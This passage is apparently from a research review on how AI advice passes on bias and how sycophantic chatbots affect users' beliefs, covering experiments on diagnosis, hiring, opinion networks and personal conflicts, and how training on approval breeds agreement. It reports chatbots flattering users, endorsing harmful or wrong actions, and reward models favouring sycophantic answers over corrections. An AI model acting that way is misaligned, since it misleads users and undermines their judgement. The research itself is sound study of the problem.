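An earlier study, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), tested what happens when people stop using a biased AI. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from images of tissue made up of dark and light cells. The correct diagnosis depended only on which color was more common. For half of the participants, a sample with more dark cells was positive and one with more light cells was negative. A fictitious AI gave correct advice on most samples but was always wrong when 40% of the cells were dark and 60% were light.

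In the first of three experiments, 169 psychology students saw 60 samples, including ten of these problem samples. Those with AI advice misclassified 2.2 of the ten on average, compared with 0.7 for those without it. Hardly anyone made mistakes on the other samples, so the difficulty of the task does not explain these errors.

In the next two experiments, people who had used the AI then worked without it. The table shows the share of problem samples they got wrong.

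| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (199 people) | AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Second | No AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Third (197 people) | AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Third | No AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People kept making the AI's mistake after its advice stopped. The error also spread to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never classified. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI first put 3.7 of the five equal samples in the category the AI would have favoured, compared with 2.7 for those who had not yet used it.

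Participants who had done the task well on their own made as many mistakes as anyone else once the AI began advising them. Most people had noticed that the AI made errors (58% of those who used it in the second experiment, and 81% of everyone in the third), but many of them still followed it.

Vicente and Matute write that biased recommendations can influence people "in the long term". Their experiments do not support this, because the second phase followed the first in the same session. Once the advice stopped, the error rate roughly halved in the second experiment but barely fell in the third. As the researchers note, people might just need time to start looking closely at the samples again.

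The study is limited as evidence of amplification for two other reasons. The AI got every problem sample wrong, while its users got about a third wrong, so they took on only part of its bias. The study also didn't test the same bad advice from a person, and a student taught the task by a mistaken teacher might well keep making the teacher's mistakes.

The medical setting was also fictional. Keith Dreyer of the American College of Radiology Data Science Institute told Scientific American that "the premise is not consistent with medical imaging". Doctors have years of training in reading scans, whereas these participants had learned the rule a few minutes earlier.

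### Choosing job candidates with a biased AI

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested a decision that people might have stronger views about. They asked 528 Americans to pick three of five job applicants to interview. Four applicants had similar qualifications. Two of them were White, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. The fifth applicant was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose them.

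A simulated AI recommended some of the applicants. Depending on the trial, it treated the racial groups equally, leaned moderately towards one, or recommended only members of one. The moderate lean either matched the bias the researchers had measured in three real language models or reversed it. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs. The last column gives the estimated probability that a participant's three choices included both White applicants.

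| AI's recommendations | White applicants' share of recommendations | Participants choosing both White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Equal | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favour White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately favour other applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Only White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| No White applicants | 0% | 9% |

Participants matched the moderately biased AI almost exactly, but followed the extremely biased AI slightly less closely. They followed the AI just as readily when it contradicted racial stereotypes. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), a summary of the study, reports that people chose mostly White applicants 90.4% of the time when the AI favoured White applicants, and mostly non-White applicants 90.7% of the time when it favoured non-White applicants.

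This is strong evidence against selective adherence in this setting, because people who preferred advice that fitted their stereotypes would have followed the AI more in one direction than the other. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiments had found selective adherence no stronger for algorithms than for human experts, and there was no sign of it here. Participants' scores on tests of racial stereotypes did not predict their choices either. But some participants may have hidden their preferences, since the résumés signalled race openly through names and memberships such as a Black student association.

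The figure of 90% also makes the effect sound larger than it was. Participants had to choose three of five applicants, one of whom was unsuitable, so they were mainly deciding which of the four good applicants to leave out. Without the AI, they picked an average of about 1.5 White applicants for each well-paid job. When the AI recommended only White applicants, they picked about 1.9. That difference could still be serious discrimination over thousands of vacancies, but the good applicants were equally qualified, so participants didn't have to pick a weaker one to follow the AI.

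People followed the AI even when they didn't trust it much. Among those who called its recommendations low quality, the chance of choosing both White applicants for a well-paid job was about 45 percentage points lower when the AI recommended no White applicants than when there was no AI. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, and people gave their opinion of the AI only after making their choices.

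Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite this experiment as the step that "closes a vicious loop". It shows that an AI's bias can pass into human decisions. But participants added nothing to that bias, and the researchers did not feed the participants' choices into another model. The experiment also had no human adviser, so it can't show whether a biased person would have had less influence than the AI.

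### When people amplify bias by themselves

People can increase bias as they pass information on, although the human chain in the faces experiment might suggest otherwise. In some older experiments, people retell a story one after another, and each retelling tends to keep certain kinds of detail and lose others. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, ran material from five of these experiments through an early OpenAI model and found biases like those of people, such as a tendency to keep details that fit gender stereotypes.

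Groups of people can also amplify a chance advantage into a lasting one without any AI. In the Music Lab experiment of 2006, thousands of people chose among 48 unknown songs. When they could see how often others had downloaded each song, early leaders attracted more downloads, and different songs succeeded in different groups.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with AI agents, using song titles and lyrics instead of recordings. Populations of agents built on 13 language models chose among 48 new songs, either without seeing earlier recommendations or while seeing running totals of them. The researchers measured how far a song's popularity when agents saw the totals differed from its popularity when they chose independently.

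By that measure, the AI populations moved about nine times as far as the people in Music Lab when the songs appeared in random order, and about four times as far when the most popular songs came first. People's choices also drifted back towards the better-liked songs over time, and the AI populations were less able to correct themselves. This supports the idea that AI amplifies bias more than people do, although the comparison is loose because the people had listened to real music and downloaded it.

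The gap between AI and people depends heavily on the model. With ranked songs, GPT-5 came close to the human result, while the small model Gemma 3 4B moved more than eight times as far as people did. More capable models generally herded less, so the average across all 13 models may exaggerate the problem in newer systems. The agents were influencing each other, so these results don't show what happens when people and AI mix.

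### Groups that mix people and AI

Two network experiments found that groups mixing people and AI can end up less divided or more varied than groups of only people or only AI. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) arranged 25 positions in a square grid and gave each one a statement about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position read the neighbouring statements, chose the one they thought the group was most likely to accept, and rewrote it. The participants were all people, all copies of the AI model Grok, or half of each.

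The researchers scored each statement as 1 for yes, −1 for no and 0 for neutral or mixed, and measured polarisation as the variance of these scores. The grids started with roughly 14 statements on one side and 11 on the other, which gives a score of about 0.99. After eight rounds, polarisation had fallen to 0.45 in the human network and 0.20 in the mixed one. The AI networks averaged 0.36.

Gaubert and colleagues call these results preliminary. They ran the AI-only network 21 times, but the human and mixed networks only once each, and on a single question. The 95% interval for the AI-only average ranged from 0.22 to 0.49, so results must have varied widely between identical networks, and the gap between the single human and mixed runs could be due to chance.

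The researchers also told participants to look for agreement. When AI-only networks were told to give their own opinion instead, final polarisation was 0.57 rather than 0.36. An AI that helps people find common ground when asked might not do so in an ordinary argument.

A group can become less polarised and more biased at the same time. The grids began with a slight majority for "yes", and in the mixed network the "no" statements disappeared, which is what amplification of a small initial bias would look like. The shift might also have been an improvement, since the AI's statements often cited health authorities, but the experiment did not score answers for accuracy.

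*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) used a similar grid for storytelling, with 879 people and the AI model GPT-4o. Every story began with a man called John who had lost his keys, and over 25 rounds participants chose a neighbour's version and elaborated on it.

People kept John, his cat and his keys in their stories, while the AI soon dropped them and drifted towards dreams and outer space. The AI-only network's stories varied widely at first but became more alike. Those from the mixed network started out more alike but ended up the most varied. Shiiku and colleagues suggest that people provided continuity while the AI provided new ideas. However, human raters gave the mixed network's stories an average of 2.3 out of 5 for creativity, compared with 2.5 for the human network's and 3.6 for the AI-only network's.

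The number of contributions suggests that each kind of network also ran only once here. Other work on creative tasks has found that adding AI reduces variety. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups searched for a target word. On average, 86% of the guesses in a game were different words in human-only groups, 58% in mixed groups, and 37% in AI-only groups. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) also found that variety fell as more people used AI, although the researchers simulated the increase in AI use by mixing work made with and without it.

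Differences between the tasks may explain part of the conflict. A story can develop in many directions, so an AI that ignores the plot adds variety, but in a search for one word, AI agents tended to keep guessing in the same small area. Variety is also more desirable in a set of stories than in a word search, where guesses should become more alike as the group gets closer to the right word.

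## Do agreeable chatbots push people further into their views?

That depends largely on what the agreeable chatbot is compared with. People who talk to one end up more sure of themselves than people who talk to a critical chatbot. But in the broadest comparison between using a chatbot and not using one, ordinary chats drew people with opposite leanings closer together. The chatbots in these experiments adapted their answers to the user, unlike the network that judged faces.

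### How often chatbots side with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models endorse what users have done. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about lying, lawbreaking and other harmful acts. In one forum post, someone had left their rubbish bags on a tree branch in a park after finding no bins. The top reply said the poster was in the wrong, because visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o sided with the poster and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

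Cheng and colleagues report that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. On the advice requests, the models endorsed the user 87% of the time on average and people did so 39% of the time, so the models did so 48 points more, or 2.2 times as often. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* described chatbots as "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm a user's view, which understates the gap on the advice requests.

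The headline figure appears to be the average of 48 points for the advice requests, 51 for the Reddit posts and 47 for the harmful acts. Only the first is a measured difference between AI and people. The human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design, because the researchers selected posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They give no human rate for the harmful acts.

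The rates of 87% and 39% also leave out most of the answers, because Cheng and colleagues counted only those that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action. This excluded 57% to 86% of each model's answers and 68% of the human ones. Based on the counts in their 2025 preprint, about 25% of all the models' answers and 12% of all the human answers were explicit endorsements. The models still endorsed users about twice as often as people did, but the gap is 13 points instead of 48.

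The 51% for the Reddit posts is hard to interpret for a different reason. The models had to say that the poster either was or wasn't in the wrong, so a coin flip would have sided with about half of the posters. A better test is whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 conflicts, each told once from each side. The model cleared both sides of blame in 25% of them.

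The choice of human baseline also matters, because a good editor and a good friend would agree with someone at different rates. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, a reply to a letter in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant.

### Arguments with friends and family

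Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four family disputes and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In one dispute, a man announced his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to stay polite and to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

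The table shows how the agreeable AI's group differed from the critical AI's group on two seven-point scales. Willingness to repair covers apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, replies in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, replies labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
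| Participant's own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the imagined disputes. Half of those who had read an agreeable reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read a critical one. The letters are somewhat closer to real behaviour than answers on a rating scale, though nobody received them.

Trust rose along with conviction. After the live chat, people rated the agreeable AI about 8% higher for competence and 9% higher for integrity, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The experiment supports the fourth link of the loop, in which belief and trust change together, but it doesn't show that either change caused the other.

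When the researchers varied the label on a reply, people trusted it more if they thought a human had written it, but it swayed their judgement no more than the same reply labelled as AI. People who thought their adviser was objective were more strongly affected by its agreement. However, the researchers measured perceived objectivity rather than assigning it, and people may call an adviser objective because it has just convinced them that they were right.

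Users seem to have had trouble recognising the flattery. About 7% of those who talked to the agreeable AI described it as objective or unbiased in their written comments, compared with 8% for the critical AI. One reason may be that chatbots rarely tell people directly that they are right. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who asked whether they were wrong to have pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a wish to understand the relationship.

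The agreeable AI also raised the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages, much less often than the critical AI did. This may help explain why people became less willing to apologise, although the researchers did not vary it separately from the AI's agreeableness.

The main weakness is that every participant got either an AI that took their side or one that took the other side, so the results don't show what people would have believed without any chat. In the live chat, the average belief in being right was about 5.2 out of 7 with the agreeable AI and 4.2 with the critical one. That difference could come from the agreeable AI raising people's belief, the critical one lowering it, or both.

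Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. A group with no chat would have avoided that problem. They also found that GPT-4o and GPT-5, without special instructions, endorsed users about as often as the agreeable AI when given the same conversations. The experiment is therefore good evidence that replacing an ordinary chatbot with a critical one would make people less sure of themselves, but much weaker evidence that ordinary chatbots make people surer than they would be on their own.

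### Political opinions

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also made people more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

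People who used chatbots that researchers had prompted to be sycophantic became more extreme and more certain in their views than people who used unprompted chatbots or were in a control condition, according to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*. Conlon and Schwardmann note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in these experiments, and that models prompted to agree or disagree only sometimes shifted them.

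Rathje and colleagues provide evidence, which Cheng and colleagues could not, that flattery can push people beyond where they would otherwise have been. But the effect came from chatbots instructed to flatter, not from the ones most people use. In the conversation loop, a user's growing certainty could in time make an ordinary chatbot behave similarly, but brief conversations can't show whether it does.

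Rathje and colleagues also separated two parts of sycophancy. One-sided presentation of facts caused the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. The results of the number puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* were consistent with this.

### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the broadest test of whether chatbots drive people apart. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each worked through ten of 30 decisions that economists commonly study. They divided money with a stranger, chose how much to invest in shares, estimated a tax bill, or rated a policy that would raise incomes but also cause inflation. Most of the decisions involved real payments. The researchers took the tasks from an earlier study, so they could not pick ones that favoured a particular result.

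For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away, talked to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talked to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Everyone experienced all three conditions, on different tasks. Both chatbots ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, and the suggested opening message included the user's leaning.

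The researchers then compared the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. If sycophancy pushes people further into their views, chatting should widen the gap between the two groups (divergence). If it pulls them away from their views, the gap should narrow (convergence).

| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | Extra-sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much likelier the AI was to raise an argument if it favoured the user's leaning | – | 29 points | 59 points |
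| Share of the AI's arguments that favoured the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between opposite-leaning groups, in standard deviations | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side but still narrowed the gap between the two groups by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the original gap. Both groups moved towards the middle by similar amounts. The estimates pointed to convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, although it was at least marginally significant in only 10. One task, on how much people would pay for coffee, showed marginally significant divergence.

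Extra sycophancy removed nearly all of the convergence but did not produce divergence. The gap was 0.03 standard deviations smaller than with no chat, which was not a significant difference, and the margin of error rules out average divergence of more than about 0.04 standard deviations.

Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, to predict the effect of a sycophantic chatbot on these tasks, and 82% wrongly predicted divergence. Only 10% expected convergence at least as large as the actual result. The survey included a definition of sycophancy and questions about it just before the prediction, which may have encouraged some respondents to expect harm.

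#### How slanted advice can bring people together

An invented example shows how this is possible. Ana and Ben each have $3 to share with a stranger. Ana leans towards sending $2.50 and Ben towards sending $0.50, so they are $2 apart. Suppose an unslanted chatbot would recommend $1.50 to both, and each moves halfway towards whatever advice they get.

| Slant towards the user | Advice to Ana | Advice to Ben | Final choices | Gap |
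|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.50 | $1.50 | $2.00 and $1.00 | $1.00 |
| $0.40 | $1.90 | $1.10 | $2.20 and $0.80 | $1.40 |
| $1.00 | $2.50 | $0.50 | $2.50 and $0.50 | $2.00 |
| $1.30 | $2.80 | $0.20 | $2.65 and $0.35 | $2.30 |

A slanted chatbot moves Ana and Ben further apart only if its advice is more extreme than their own plans. If the slant is smaller, the chatbot still flatters both of them but brings them closer together, though less than an impartial adviser would. The ordinary chatbot in the experiment resembles the one in the second row, and the extra-sycophantic chatbot resembles the one in the third.

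Conlon and Schwardmann also propose that users expect some flattery and correct for it. If Ana knows that the chatbot shifts its advice by $0.40 in her favour, she can subtract that amount and learn as much as she would from an impartial adviser. A chatbot that flatters her more than she expects would still mislead her. This would explain why people learned from the ordinary chatbot but not from the extra-sycophantic one.

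The evidence for this correction is indirect, because the researchers did not ask users how slanted they thought the chatbot was. They point out that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, which would make sense if experience had taught them to discount flattery. But these users also found the chats more useful, so they may have converged more because they gave the advice more weight. The explanation also conflicts with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people were equally likely to describe agreeable and critical advisers as objective.

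There is better evidence that the chatbot supplied useful information. On tasks with a correct answer, people who talked to the ordinary chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller. Convergence was also greater in conversations where the AI stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing arguments. These last two patterns are correlations, and people who already had doubts may have drawn more opposing arguments from the chatbot.

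Information may not be the whole explanation. It might be expected to produce more convergence on tasks with a correct answer than on matters of taste, but the two did not differ significantly. The chat also gave people about three minutes to reconsider, while the group without a chat did not have to wait. Conlon and Schwardmann found no link between chat length and convergence, but every chat had to last between two and a half and four minutes, so there was little variation to study. The extra-sycophantic chatbot gave people just as long to think but produced almost no convergence, which counts against a simple effect of time unless the flattery cancelled it out.

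People also became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, even as their choices moved away from their initial preference. Greater certainty after a chat therefore does not by itself show that someone has become more committed to their initial view. However, one-sided evidence can also make people more certain, as the Bayesian models showed.

#### Whether the result applies to other chatbots

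Conlon and Schwardmann sent their 60 standard opening messages (one for each leaning on each task) to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all 102 were less sycophantic than the extra-sycophantic one. The researchers found no significant trend among models released since 2024.

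That makes it unlikely that they happened to choose unusually balanced models. But all the messages were about the same 30 decisions, and a model that offers counterarguments about investing may be less likely to offer them about a quarrel with someone's sister.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether trust reinforces itself. Growing trust in an agreeable chatbot might have made later chats more influential, but the effect of chatting did not change across the ten tasks. Participants switched between two models and two sets of instructions, though, so they had little chance to come to trust one chatbot. They also never returned to the same decision, so the experiment can't show whether an agreeable answer leads to a more one-sided question the next time.

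### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say how much each difference matters.

| | Subject | What the agreeable chatbot was compared with | Effect of unprompted chatbots | Effect of chatbots prompted to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | A critical chatbot | Not tested | More conviction than with a critical chatbot |
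| Rathje and colleagues | Politics | Unprompted and critical chatbots, and a control condition | None on attitudes | More extreme and more certain attitudes |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 mostly economic decisions | No chat | Convergence | No significant change from no chat |

#### The comparison group

The best-supported explanation is the choice of comparison group, because Conlon and Schwardmann's results show directly how much it matters. Their more sycophantic chatbot left people 0.18 standard deviations further apart than their other chatbot did. Comparison with a group that had no chat shows that the more sycophantic chatbot had only stopped people from coming together. Without that group, Conlon and Schwardmann might have concluded that sycophancy drives people apart.

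Naveed and Fain found a similar pattern with opinions. They had 200 people use one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini to discuss a four-day working week, bans on single-use plastics and social media moderation. The default version had no special instructions, two were told to be agreeable, one mildly and one strongly, and an "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement. Opinions moved further from neutral in 28% of discussions with the default version, 28% with the mildly agreeable one and 26% with the strongly agreeable one, but 19% with the objective one. People lost confidence in their opinion in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% with the default.

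The default version's results resemble those of the two flattering versions, while the objective version's differ. But the share of people who changed their opinion in any direction did not differ significantly between the versions, and the researchers report the figures on stronger opinions only as a description. The study also had no comparison group that skipped the chat. The results suggest that an AI that challenges people can unsettle their views, but they don't show that the other three versions made anyone more extreme than they would otherwise have been.

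The choice of comparison group doesn't fully explain why the two studies' results differ. Rathje and colleagues' flattering chatbots made people more extreme than the control condition did, while Conlon and Schwardmann's left people about where they would have been with no chat. Some of that gap might come from the instructions, since one team may have asked for more flattery than the other. Nobody has compared the two sets of chatbots on the same measure of flattery.

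#### New information

A chatbot can change people's minds even while flattering them if it tells them things they hadn't considered. The evidence for this is fairly consistent. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the balance of arguments predicted convergence better than agreement did, and much better than flattery did. Rathje and colleagues attributed growing extremity to one-sided facts.

This could account for the results on personal conflicts. A chatbot can give users new information about tax brackets, but its only information about a quarrel comes from one side. If Ruth complains that her sister ignored her at a party, the chatbot can't tell her that the sister had just lost her job. It could still suggest that there might be another explanation, but the agreeable AI in Cheng and colleagues' experiment rarely did. No experiment has varied how much new information a chatbot offers about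 a personal conflict, so this is still a conjecture.

#### The subject

People may also defend their own conduct or politics more strongly than a view about investing. Conlon and Schwardmann tested part of this idea and found no significant difference between moral tasks and other tasks. But their moral tasks involved strangers and small sums, and nobody had to admit to hurting a friend. The researchers suggest that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are at stake.

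In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the difference in effect between agreeable and critical replies was about twice as large for imagined disputes as for people's own. We would expect the opposite if personal involvement strengthened the effect. But the people with real conflicts had a longer conversation and could argue back, and they had chosen milder cases in which both sides might have a point. Comparing the two experiments therefore can't show how much personal involvement matters.

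#### Attitudes and choices

Conlon and Schwardmann's other measures offer little support for the idea that people become more extreme on rating scales, where nothing is at stake, but not in choices with real money. After a chat with the ordinary chatbot, people who had leaned in opposite directions moved closer in their guesses about what others would choose, and did not become significantly more confident in opposite answers. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the letters followed the same pattern as the ratings. But no one has measured both attitudes and consequential choices about the same personal or political dispute.

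### Do people want chatbots that agree with them?

People prefer agreeable chatbots to critical ones, but there is little evidence that they want more agreement than ordinary chatbots already provide.

Cheng and colleagues found that people rated the agreeable AI's answers as higher in quality, and Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots and chose them over disagreeable ones. People also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, much as Sharma and colleagues' participants noticed bias only in the chatbot that challenged them. But Cheng's and Rathje's studies both compared the agreeable AI with one that set out to disagree, and people may dislike an AI that calls their behaviour unacceptable without wanting one that approves of everything.

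In an experiment Hall and Hart published in October 2026, 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots, according to a Korean account, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026). One chatbot validated their views, one challenged them, and the third was a popular model with its default settings. People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer and more detailed replies.

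The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. This fits Naveed and Fain's results and suggests that people who keep a chatbot's default settings already get something close to validation. However, Hall and Hart measured how much people felt they had learned, not whether they handled the relationship better. People who have to defend themselves may also write more without thinking more carefully.

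Naveed and Fain's participants rated the objective version lower than the default on a five-point scale, by about 0.8 of a point for respect, 0.6 for satisfaction and 0.5 for trust. Their ratings of the two flattering versions did not differ significantly from those of the default on any of these measures. But the versions differed widely in accuracy in a separate test, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the default 60%, and the strongly agreeable version 9%.

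Those tests used factual questions, but the participants discussed policy questions with no right answer, so the results don't show that people knowingly prefer false answers. The objective version may also have sounded colder. Its instructions changed its manner as well as its willingness to disagree, and Naveed and Fain can't tell which change lowered its ratings.

A study by Sun and Wang (2026) separated agreement from flattery in conversations about self-driving cars. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, agreement without flattery increased people's trust in the AI but left their attitudes to self-driving cars largely unchanged. Agreement can therefore build trust without strengthening the belief it endorses. In a feedback loop, both trust and belief would grow, so this result supports only half of the loop. It also suggests that an AI can win trust without compliments, although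 Rathje and colleagues found that compliments make a conversation more pleasant.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested most directly whether people want more sycophancy than they already get. After each chat, participants rated its usefulness and how much they enjoyed it from 1 to 5, and said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task. They knew that the researchers would act on a few of these choices. The extra-sycophantic chatbot scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment. Participants chose to keep the same chatbot about 65% of the time, and extra sycophancy reduced that share by 1.5 percentage points, a marginally significant difference.

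These effects count against the idea that more flattery always wins more users, but they are too small to suggest that flattery put people off. GPT-5.2 was also more popular than the older GPT-4o by a much wider margin (5.6 points for keeping the same chatbot), which suggests that users valued something other than extra agreement.

These findings fit a pattern in which users like a chatbot more as it agrees with them more, up to a point, after which their liking levels off or falls. A critical adviser is well below that point, and ordinary chatbots seem to be close to it, perhaps because their developers trained them on user approval. If they are, competition for users would tend to keep chatbots about as agreeable as they are now.

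How much agreement people prefer may also depend on what they want from the conversation. Before some decision tasks, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they would rather discuss the current task or a later one with an AI. Participants were more likely to want help with tasks that were complicated or had a correct answer, and less likely to want it with moral ones. They seem to have been looking mainly for information, but someone who turns to a chatbot after an argument with a partner may be looking for comfort.

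## Does the loop appear in model training and everyday use?

Parts of the loop appear in both. Training on user approval can make a chatbot more agreeable, and OpenAI believes this contributed to the excessive agreeableness of an update it withdrew in 2025. There are also records of people whose false beliefs grew during long conversations with chatbots. But nobody has yet traced a full round of the training loop, in which a model changes its users' beliefs and their reactions then make the next model more biased. Glickman and Sharot's experiment did not include retraining either.

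### How approval can train agreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually trains a chatbot with the help of a second model, called a reward model. Raters pick the better of two answers, and the reward model learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer. Developers then tune the chatbot to produce answers that score higher.

If raters have a taste for agreement, the reward model learns it, and agreement becomes part of the chatbot's target.

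Even a slight preference among raters for agreeable answers can make a chatbot much more agreeable. In a common type of reward model, the chance that a rater picks one answer over another is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that raters pick the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 53% of the time, which makes d about 0.12. In theory, training multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by e^(d/β), where β sets how heavily developers penalise changes to the original model. A chatbot that agreed half the time before training would agree 77% of the time afterwards with β at 0.1, and 92% with β at 0.05.

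Raters also care about accuracy, which can outweigh their taste for agreement. The danger is greatest where they can't tell which answer is accurate.

Much of this account comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers labelled 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features and estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

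The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. Those sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive, since the researchers picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

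Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. However, the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, which suggests causes besides human ratings.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and on April 28 it began withdrawing it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

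The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes involving memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Approval affected both the model's training and the decision to release it. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and based its decision on the users' reaction.

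This episode is the best real-world evidence that user approval can make a chatbot more agreeable. However, the evidence comes from OpenAI's early assessment of several simultaneous changes, and the company's account includes no results for a model trained with the ratings alone. The episode also doesn't show that the chatbot changed users' beliefs, or that changed beliefs led to different ratings.

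### Other sources of agreement

Newer studies suggest that human ratings are only part of the explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), examined three collections of ratings. The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer and how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Source of ratings | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
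|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters for Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Users of the website Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Raters in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the preference for agreement as weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate, such as when the user is right. That doesn't fit Chatbot Arena well, where raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 14 percentage points when the user made a valid factual claim, but by 23 points when the user made an invalid moral one. These raters are also the most like ordinary people rating a chatbot. The researchers didn't train models on the ratings, so a small preference could still have a large effect in training.

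AI judges can reward agreement too. The Meta team had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the instructions rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on instructions for 20 values, and on instructions for their opposites. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when trained on the values and 36.9% when trained on their opposites. The researchers had chosen values likely to encourage agreement. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

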